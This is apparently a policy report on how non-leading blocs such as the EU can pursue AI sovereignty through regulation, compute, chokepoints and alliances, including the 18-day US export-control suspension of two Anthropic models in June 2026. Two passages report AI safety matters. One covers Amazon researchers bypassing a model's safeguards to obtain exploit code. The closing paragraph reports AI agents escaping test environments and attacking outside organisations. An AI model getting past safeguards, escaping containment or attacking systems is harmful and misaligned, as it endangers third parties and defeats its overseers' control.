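# Strategic options for a non-leading bloc in frontier AI: regulation, compute and alliances

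## What a bloc without a leading AI developer wants, and how far behind it is

Companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI models. A *non-leading bloc* is a group of states that acts together on AI and hosts no developer at that level. The European Union is the largest example. Policy writers more often use the term *middle powers* for any economically or politically important state or bloc other than the United States and China, which also includes Japan, South Korea, Canada and the United Kingdom. A non-leading bloc can regulate AI, buy it, build parts of it or bargain over it. Which of these makes sense depends on what the bloc wants and how far behind it is.

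### Basic terms

AI depends on several layers of industry, called the *AI stack*: minerals and energy, chips, data centres and cloud services, models, and applications. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the stack into 14 layers and 137 elements and records which countries have a place in it. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, while production on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnam has one position through its firms and four through its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Neither kind of position is enough to give a government control, because it may have no authority over a data centre on its territory, and a company based there may have all its factories abroad.

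A *frontier model* is a general AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. On the capability index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models and chips, every top model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Most writers still count China as a leader because its lag is short and it has many developers. EU law uses a broader category, the *general-purpose AI model*, which covers any model that can perform a wide range of tasks, including many weaker than frontier models.

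*Compute* is the processing capacity that developers use to train models and that everyone needs to run them. Analysts measure it in chips (usually converted into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip), in the electrical power of data centres, or in total arithmetic operations (FLOP). Estimates can differ a good deal depending on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the technical annex to a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts China's share of world compute at 11.5% by electrical power but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work.

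An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run on their own machines because its developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training. The developer cannot switch it off afterwards, though users still need chips to run it. Open-weight is a weaker condition than open-source. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, criticised the French developer Mistral for publishing the weights of its Large 3 model while withholding the training data, which hinders proper testing for legal compliance. The weights are enough for a government that fears losing access, but a regulator who wants to know what went into the model also needs the data.

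### Four aims that "sovereignty" runs together

*AI sovereignty* is the practical ability to decide how people use AI and to keep it running if a foreign government or company objects. Many definitions are looser. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes sovereign AI strategies as ones that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests, which could cover almost any policy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* divides sovereignty by layer into infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent. This helps identify dependencies but doesn't explain why a bloc should mind them. There are at least four reasons, and they call for different policies.

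One is continuity of supply. A bloc wants the models, cloud services and chips it relies on to keep working, and it fears a *cut-off*, in which a government or supplier withdraws any of them. This happened in June 2026, when a US export-control directive led the American developer Anthropic to suspend two models for all users (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). Mistral now pitches to businesses that are nervous about losing access to closed AI (Nolan, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, 2026).

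The bloc also wants to decide what AI may do in its hospitals, courts and workplaces, and to make foreign suppliers comply. This control is separate from security of supply, because a country could have a secure supply of models and no say over how they behave.

The bloc also wants economic return, which includes profits, jobs, tax revenue and the know-how that comes from building things. Downloaded open weights help a lot with continuity but provide little economic return.

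Finally, a bloc may want influence over values and safety, including the safety of models it neither builds nor hosts. Domestic control cannot fully secure this, because a serious accident with a model abroad could also harm people within the bloc.

These aims can conflict. If a company holds a model back because of European rules, the EU gains control over use but loses some supply. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the four companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. European rules account for at most that 11%, since it counts delays of every cause, and the UK reached 7% without being subject to the EU's AI Act. Even so, a bloc may not be able to have both strict rules and same-day access to every new model.

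### The size of the gap

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, nearly 14 times the European total. In generative AI, which produces text, images and code, the ratio was about 51 to 1. American investment also grew faster, by 160% in a year compared with 7% in Europe.

| Measure | US | China | Europe | UK | Japan | South Korea | Source |
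|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 ($ billion) | 285.9 | 12.4 | 20.9 | 5.9 | 1.1 | 1.8 | Stanford HAI |
| Share of world AI chip compute, 2026 | 72% | 9.9% | 5.1% (EU only) | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.4% | EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute |

The investment figures cover venture capital and similar financing. They omit government funds, so they understate investment in China. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese state guidance funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The figures also omit what the large technology companies spend out of their own revenue, and this spending now makes up most AI investment.

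Brookings expected Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the latest guidance for the first four alone at $720–740 billion as of the end of October. Futurum's *AI Capex 2026* (2026) recorded a $50 billion target for Oracle early in the year, which would bring the total for all five to about $770–790 billion. Some of that is not for AI, but at this rate the five companies spend about €30 billion in a little over two weeks. The EU hopes to raise that amount in total for its *gigafactories*, planned data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each.

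The usual estimate of Europe's share of world compute is about 5%. Europe 2031 assumes this figure in its forecast, setting it a little below the 6–7% that analysts had reported for early 2025. A more recent count supports it. EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026), using data from November, puts the 27 EU states at 5.1%. The tracker's American and Chinese shares match those in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so the two probably draw on the same data and should not count as separate confirmation. The tracker's Chinese share is also about twice what Europe 2031 gives in H100-equivalents, which suggests that all these estimates are imprecise.

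Absolute figures for compute are less reliable. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, gives Europe about 123,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026 and the United States about 1.4 million. The tracker's per-head figures imply roughly 1.4 million for the EU and nearly 20 million for the United States. Growth within the year cannot explain a difference of more than tenfold, so the two sources must cover different sets of machines. The ratio between the United States and Europe is the number to rely on because it is much more consistent, at 11 to 1 in the RAND study and 14 to 1 in the tracker.

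Counting by location also overstates how much compute Europeans control, because some of the machines in Europe belong to the five American companies mentioned above. Epoch AI calculates from chip purchases that those companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The best European model is Mistral Large 4, which Mistral released in preview in October 2026. *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026) ranks France third in the world because of this model, but France is still far behind the United States and China. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that it scored 38 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, the highest score for a model from outside the United States and China but below open models from four Chinese companies.

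On 27 October Artificial Analysis published a new version of its index in which 60% of the evaluations are private or have secret answers, so that developers cannot easily prepare for them. Mistral's Large 4 fell from 38 to 25, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an automated summary of a French news report, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. The gap between them grew from 20 points to 33, although neither model had changed. The wider gap is probably the more accurate measure, because a dozen open models lost between 12 and 16 points in the same revision, as one would expect if developers had been tuning them towards public tests. On the new index Large 4 ties with Meta's Muse Spark Open, which is hard to reconcile with Mistral's claim that Large 4 significantly outperforms every open-weight model from the US or Europe.

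Index points do not convert neatly into time, but as a rough guide, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Large 4 trails the best open-weight models, so it must trail the best closed ones by longer. Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) reports that Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, expects to catch up with the American leaders within months, but the investment and compute figures give little reason to expect this. A more modest goal would be to stay a steady distance behind at lower cost, as a *fast follower*.

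The EU and the US hardly differ in their use of AI. According to the tracker, individual use of generative AI in the EU is at 109% of the American level and business adoption is at 101%. The number of large-scale models per head, however, is at 9%. The EU therefore heavily uses a technology it mostly does not make, so losing access would do it more harm.

### Six strategies

Chatham House offers middle powers four strategies. One is to *specialise*, or become indispensable in one part of the stack, ideally at a *chokepoint*, a step that few suppliers control and that others cannot quickly replace. The standard example is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. It is hard to guess which steps will matter in the 2030s and then to keep hold of the companies that control them. Chatham House now counts Google's 2014 purchase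 of the British AI company DeepMind for over $500 million as a major strategic loss, although it looked at the time like a vote of confidence in British AI.

A state that *aligns* commits to one superpower in return for access. The United Arab Emirates did this from a strong position, trading capital and energy for a place as the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme. Alignment is quick and spares a country most development costs, but it depends on the superpower staying willing for a long time. States that *share* pool money, rules and bargaining power. The EU has gone furthest with this, but Chatham House still says it "will not become a frontier AI leader". A state that *hedges* mixes suppliers and builds its own systems only where independence is essential. Japan uses Nvidia chips and American clouds while paying for Japanese-language models for government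 services. Hedging requires skilled staff to make the parts work together, and it may make every supplier suspicious.

This list omits two strategies: building at the frontier and regulating. Chatham House mentions joint model projects under sharing, but a project to match the leaders would cost so much more that it needs separate treatment. The paper also treats common rules as a form of sharing, and its conclusion names regulatory leadership as a source of standing. But regulation works through the size of a market, and a bloc can regulate without chips or a model of its own. Its rules can also spread beyond its borders through the *Brussels effect*, in which firms adopt EU rules everywhere or other states copy them.

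The practical mechanisms open to a bloc fit these strategies as follows.

| Mechanism | Strategy | Aim it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Holding chokepoints as leverage | Specialise | Continuity of supply |
| Regulating models built elsewhere | Regulate | Control over use |
| Domestic computing capacity | Share or hedge; necessary for building | Continuity of supply |
| Joint frontier model | Build and share | Influence, economic return |
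| Fast-follower model | Hedge | Continuity of supply |
| Applying other countries' models | Align or hedge, and specialise in applications | Economic return |
| Alliance with the United States | Align | Continuity of supply, while relations last |
| Alliance among middle powers | Share | Continuity of supply, through joint bargaining |
| Safety research and testing | Specialise | Influence over values and safety |

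*Talent outflow*, the net departure of researchers, engineers and founders, weakens the bloc's position in every row of the table. *Free-riding*, benefiting from development or safety work without sharing its cost, is mostly a problem for the joint projects and for safety research, because a member can use the results even if it didn't help pay for them.

### The main positions

Brookings argues for "managed interdependence". Middle powers would accept that they cannot own the whole AI stack, pool resources for the parts that need scale, and keep enough alternatives at the important layers that no single supplier can dictate terms. Brookings thinks their best opportunity is in AI for factories, power grids and hospitals, where buyers care about who controls the system as well as what it costs.

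Anton Leicht, a policy analyst who writes on middle powers, usually favours closer integration with American suppliers, but has also written about a $500 billion project to build a rival model. In *Building liberal compute*, Grimm comes close to Leicht's usual view on one point, arguing that American AI companies will not move to Europe but that Europeans can work to attract their data centres.

Advocates of independent European capacity want Europe to own more of the AI stack. Europe 2031 imagines the continent tripling its share of world compute to 15% by 2031, on the reasoning that foreign governments and companies would hesitate to restrict a region that owns a meaningful share. The independence would be partial, since the plan depends on American chips and investment by American AI companies.

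Others object to the race itself. They argue that if competition between developers makes AI dangerous, a European frontier project would increase the danger by adding another competitor. They think the bloc should instead use access to its market and its control over chip-making equipment to press the US and China to agree on limits.

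## Who can cut off whom: dependence on foreign AI and the leverage held in return

The suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 is the clearest case of a cut-off so far. *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes it as the first time the US government used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. The countries that lost access also make things that American AI companies need, and analysts disagree about whether this gives them any leverage.

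### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to the partners in Project Glasswing, a group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

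On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the letter put both models under export controls for every location outside the United States and all foreign persons. Anthropic would need a licence before giving any of them access. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

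Under US export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even when that person is in the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic complied but objected. It described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. In later tests, every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes an open letter in which nearly 80 security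 executives and experts make much the same point. The administration says it turned to export controls only after pleading with the company for hours.

European governments had no warning and little to offer in return. On 14 June the European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). A day later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one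 (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). Brussels also negotiated, and had to do so with the White House because Anthropic could no longer decide who used its models.

Access came back in stages. Lutnick's second letter, sent on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but left the requirement for Fable 5 in place (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained Mythos 5 first. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and customers could use Fable 5 again the next day.

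Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. It also promised the US government early access to important new models, advance copies of its threat reports, and staff and computing power for joint testing. It made no comparable promises to the allies who had lost access.

The US export controls were probably not aimed at Europe. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that the administration was worried about cybersecurity at home and chose export controls because they were the strongest measure it could use at short notice, with harm to allies as a side effect. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, also sees a kneejerk reaction, and concludes that European fears were overblown because Washington has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies. This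 is somewhat reassuring about motives, but a threat of retaliation can only restrain a government that considers whom it might hurt, and by Leicht's account the White House had not seriously considered its allies.

### How a cut-off works at each layer

| Layer | Main US legal power | How soon it bites | What softens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Export licence requirement, imposed by private letter | Hours | Rival models; open weights already downloaded |
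| Cloud | Sanctions, and possibly export controls | Hours to days | Backups and software that can move to another provider |
| Chips | Export licence requirement, including for chips made abroad | Months to years | Installed chips keep running; stockpiles |

The June order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. The procedure is quick because few people have to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

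The legal basis looks weak. Mayer Brown identifies two grounds in the letter: a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Nobody had used the second before to require licences for every foreigner. The letter also treated remote access to a model as an export, although the department had published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not one. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department the power to control remote access.

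No court has settled the question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued but dropped the case once access returned. The government can therefore try the same thing again. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review process the president set up on 2 June.

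A customer cannot stockpile access to a model that runs on somebody else's servers. The nearest equivalent is to keep a copy of an open-weight model and enough chips to run it. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, thought the short-term harm in June was small because GPT-5.5 and open models could do most of the same work. But GPT-5.5 is also American, so the US government could have restricted it in the same way. Barczentewicz, in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, puts the best Chinese open model then available five or six months behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He considers that lag tolerable for much office work but dangerous in cyberdefence, where an attacker with the better model finds vulnerabilities first.

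Europe has more to lose in cloud services, because so much ordinary software runs on them. American providers supply about two-thirds of the EU's cloud services, according to CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash*, which describes a scenario in which Washington asks them to cut off Denmark in a confrontation over Greenland. The established legal route would be sanctions. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared an emergency can forbid American companies to deal with named foreign people and organisations. If the theory behind the June letter holds, the Commerce Department could perhaps do something similar by letter, since it would then have authority over remote access in general. A hospital or tax office could switch to another cloud provider, but it would first have to move its data and adapt its software, which it can do quickly only if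 it has prepared.

Relying on American cloud firms also puts confidentiality at risk. The CLOUD Act of 2018 obliges US providers to hand over data in their control in response to a valid US warrant or court order, even if the data is stored in Europe. Encryption helps if only the customer holds the keys, but that is hard to combine with AI services, which normally have to read the data to process it. The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort public-sector services into four security levels and effectively exclude American-owned providers from the highest. Barczentewicz objects that this would deny the best AI to defence and intelligence agencies, which need it most.

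Chips are the easiest layer to block, but cutting them off would take the longest to do harm. Leicht points out that the legal authority already exists, that supply runs through a single American company, Nvidia, and that other buyers in the United States would readily take the stock. US policy on chips has changed several times. A January 2025 rule, summarised in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, tied access to advanced chips and models to security conditions. Shamir recalls that it put western Europe in a favoured tier and much of eastern Europe in a lower one. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. In 2025 it also imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 chips for China and then reversed it. Europe already accepts some conditions. IMD's *Digital sovereignty is not choosing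 Washington over Beijing* (2026) notes that Europe imports $40 billion of American AI chips and keeps them out of "destinations of concern".

A bloc that could buy no more chips would still have its installed ones, so the damage would build up as they aged and demand grew. Chips are the one layer where a stockpile makes sense, and Brookings suggests that middle powers buy and maintain one jointly. It would be expensive because unused chips earn nothing and newer models soon outclass them. Brookings also mentions the Japanese chip-maker Rapidus and South Korea's Samsung as regional sources worth supporting, but does not expect them to close the gap at the frontier.

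### ASML and the foreign direct product rule

Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, but US export law still covers those chips because the *foreign direct product rule* lets the Commerce Department control goods made abroad if their makers used certain American technology or software. A related rule, *de minimis*, covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of American parts, and the department can lower that share to zero. Together, the two rules let Washington control many products that no American company makes, including ASML's lithography machines, which writers on European leverage usually mention first.

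Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* examines how much influence ASML gives the Dutch government, drawing on interviews with senior former Dutch and American officials about their negotiations of 2022–24. The United States wanted the Netherlands to stop selling China older immersion DUV machines, which can still print fairly advanced chips. It restricted its own equipment exports in October 2022 and reached a private deal with the Dutch in January 2023. Dutch controls followed in June. ASML kept shipping under temporary licences, and China's share of its sales rose from 14% to 29% in a year. In October 2023 Washington lowered the de minimis threshold to zero for some further ASML machines, and so claimed direct authority over them. The Dutch adopted matching controls in September 2024, after which the American claim no longer applied.

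Dylan concludes that Dutch leverage mostly does not explain the delays or the American decision to restrict US firms first, which a US official at the time called a "down payment". The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked the temporary licences soon after Washington found out about them. American officials could have used the foreign direct product rule throughout, and one called it a "pistol on the table". They held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and none of the former US officials mentioned a fear of Dutch retaliation.

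Former officials may well remember being less constrained than they were. In addition, the talks were about sales to China, and nobody tested what would happen if the Dutch refused to supply the factories that make American chips. Even so, this is the best evidence on the subject, and ASML should be the case where a chokepoint is most likely to give leverage.

The United States can use the foreign direct product rule to block ASML's sales but not to compel them, so the Netherlands could in principle withhold machines from the suppliers of American companies. Washington could retaliate, however, because ASML relies on American parts and technology. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego builds the light source for every extreme ultraviolet machine, another in San Jose makes inspection tools, and ASML needs a US Department of Energy licence to manufacture the extreme ultraviolet machines. If the United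 States blocked exports of the light sources, ASML could not build its most advanced machines for anyone.

A halt to exports would therefore hurt ASML first, then the suppliers, mostly Dutch and European, on which it spent €16 billion in 2024. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) reports that less than 1% of ASML's revenue comes from Europe, so sales there could not replace those lost abroad. Its largest customer is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. TSMC could keep using the machines it has, and would be hurt later, when it could not open new production lines. ASML makes only about 70 extreme ultraviolet machines a year. Recalling service engineers would do harm sooner, because the machines need on-site specialists whose skills take years to learn. Germany could have a similar effect by withholding the mirrors that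 only Zeiss makes, but those go straight to ASML, which would again be hurt first.

Export control is a national power under EU law, so the decision belongs to the Dutch government, and Casteels observes that the US prefers to deal with one government at a time. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls on chip equipment for China. If they did not, the foreign direct product rule would extend to any machine with even one American component. As of July, the Dutch had responded by sending a trade delegation to lobby against the bill.

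### Memory, materials and the EU market

High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, may be a stronger position than lithography because it works faster. Nvidia cannot finish a processor without it, so a shortage would show up in deliveries once stocks ran out, probably within months. But the leading producers are South Korean. The American company Micron makes it too, and could serve part of the demand. Korean factories also use American design software and equipment, which gives Washington a means to retaliate. Europe has little to offset this: Siemens had only about 13% of the market for chip-design software and still relied on American technology, according to Dubach (2026), in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?*

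Japan and Europe supply many of the wafers and chemicals that chip factories use. CEPA's *Europe's Tech Still Packs a Punch* counts both chemicals and lithography as strengths on which Europe could build its digital sovereignty. Factories use up chemicals every day, so withholding them would hurt sooner than withholding machines. Chemicals also probably contain less American technology for Washington to exploit. But a chemical is usually easier to replace than an extreme ultraviolet machine, and the first factories to run short would be in Taiwan and South Korea, whose help a European bloc would want.

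The EU's market is a different kind of leverage because Washington has no legal means of blocking its use. If the EU restricted what American companies may sell there, they would lose revenue at once, though the United States could retaliate. Steptoe's *The EU's upcoming tech sovereignty regulations could further disrupt US-EU trade negotiations* puts the annual US surplus in technology trade with the EU at $30 billion. Choosing what to restrict is difficult because shutting out American cloud providers or models would cut off the EU's own users. Advertising, public contracts or intellectual property would make better targets because European users could do without the American supplier or would not notice the change.

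The EU's formal tool against economic coercion is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023. It allows tariffs, limits on services and investment, exclusion from public contracts, and export restrictions. The EU has never used it. Steptoe thinks it could even stop ASML's exports. That would partly answer the objection that only the Dutch can decide, because the instrument works by qualified majority and no single country has a veto. The Commission first examines the case, normally for up to four months. The member states then have about two months to decide whether coercion took place, and the EU must try to negotiate before it acts.

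The instrument would have been useless in June 2026. The suspension ended after 18 days, long before the first stage could have finished. The regulation also defines coercion as an attempt to make the EU or a member state change its policy, and the letter to Anthropic contained no demand on Europe. The instrument would be much better suited to a long dispute in which Washington wanted a policy change, such as weaker EU digital rules.

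### Whether the leverage would work

Dylan proposes three conditions for real leverage. The other side must be unable to replace what the middle power controls, it must lose more from a stoppage than the middle power does, and the middle power must be able to survive retaliation for as long as it takes. ASML clearly meets only the first.

Barczentewicz wants to change the balance of losses through what he calls reciprocal dependency. Europe would build large data centres and host American companies' computing there. If those centres served American as well as European customers, he argues, cutting off Europe would hurt Americans directly, and Washington would care about this more than about lost foreign revenue. American developers need the capacity. Shamir, who makes a similar case, notes that Anthropic tightened its usage limits in March 2026 because it was short of compute, and by May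 had agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a cluster.

A reader of Shamir's article replied that hosting the servers would not protect Europe's access. The June order applied to a company and reached foreigners inside its American offices, so Europe could host every server and still be cut off. This seems right, but Barczentewicz's claim is that Washington would not cut Europe off, not that it could not. That claim appears to assume that a cutoff would also hurt Americans. Washington could bar European users while American customers kept using the same machines in Europe. Those customers would lose service only if a European government shut down the data centres in response. Hosting therefore lets Europe threaten a shutdown, but this deters Washington only if the threat is believable.

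The June order harmed Americans too, but only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. The next order may therefore be easier to confine to foreigners. If so, Europe will lose the accidental protection it had when cutting off foreigners also meant harming Americans.

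Leicht's $500 billion plan for a rival frontier model would need about three million Nvidia chips. Its "coercion shield" is an open threat meant only to keep those chips available. If Washington blocked them, the coalition would restrict supplies of extreme ultraviolet machines, raw materials and, if East Asia joined, memory. Leicht agrees that chokepoints are usually of limited use. He thinks this case is more promising because a whole coalition would make the threat and because it would also target Nvidia, which cannot stay in business without those inputs and has influence with the administration. The demand is also small, since the United States would only have to keep selling.

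Leicht himself doubts that South Korea or Japan would reliably join the coalition, given their need for American security guarantees. Without those two countries, it would have no memory chips and far fewer materials. He also expects Washington to offer individual members favourable deals to leave. And the shield would use up the coalition's best bargaining positions to protect one project, leaving nothing to secure access to American models if that project failed.

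Brookings argues that middle powers should not use their supply positions as leverage, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It warns that even a carefully presented joint effort could lead Washington to attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use security ties to discourage members or impose tariffs on semiconductors. It would rather let mutual dependence encourage restraint on both sides without threats.

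The Dutch case also counts against this view. Mutual dependence was plain to everyone in 2022, but the former officials whom Dylan interviewed did not recall it restraining them. Their belief in alliances did restrain them, but a later administration might not share it. Brookings is probably right that open threats are dangerous, since Europe would have trouble surviving American retaliation in trade, finance and defence. But its alternative still works only if the other side notices what it could lose.

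One recent negotiation suggests how much leverage these positions currently provide. Before the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain alliance, in late June, France obtained informal guarantees that members would not have to copy US export controls on products such as ASML's machines, according to Reiners. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, then went to Washington mainly to ask for a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but did not get one.

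## Regulating models built elsewhere

Europe has so far won few promises from Washington through its leverage over supply chains. Its market gives it more direct power over foreign developers, because a government can set conditions for selling to people on its territory wherever the seller is based. The EU has gone further in using this power than any other non-leading bloc. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on companies that build general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

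### How the AI Act reaches a foreign developer

The duties begin when a developer *places a model on the market*, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time for commercial distribution or use, even free of charge. The Act therefore applies to providers anywhere in the world, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Most foreign developers must also appoint a representative in the EU. A company can avoid these duties by staying out of the European market, but not by moving its offices or training its models elsewhere.

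Every developer of a general-purpose model must adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Unless the model is free and open-source, the developer must also keep technical documentation and give companies that build on the model the information they need. This exemption does not cover models with *systemic risk*, meaning capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale. Article 55 of the AI Act also requires developers of these models to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft, and test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave.

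The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in training, so 10,000 chips would exceed the threshold in about a month. Because the threshold measures compute rather than danger, a developer may argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below it.

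Article 55 is short and general. A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, turns the duties into detailed commitments in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

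Signing the Code gives a company limited legal protection. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a company may use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but only a formal European standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. The most detailed safety rules in the system therefore bind only the companies that chose to sign them.

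Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective measures. The Commission can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The 3% cap is the higher one for any company with turnover above €500 million, which includes all the large American developers.

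The procedure is in a separate regulation, which Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces. Inspectors may ask for source code, model weights and access to the machines that host the model. They may also tell the developer to switch off any logging that would let it trace what they do. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings before it can be fined. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

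The Commission can also remove a model already on sale. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This is the harshest sanction in the Act and probably the hardest to use. Withdrawing a leading model would deprive European hospitals and businesses of access, as Washington did in June, and a recall could not reach open weights already downloaded. Fines are a more credible threat because they cost European users nothing directly.

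### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. In its requests, the Office assumed that developers had used that period to prepare their documentation. It asked those with systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55.

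Two summer incidents soon became the main concern. In July OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent running on its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the first incident from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

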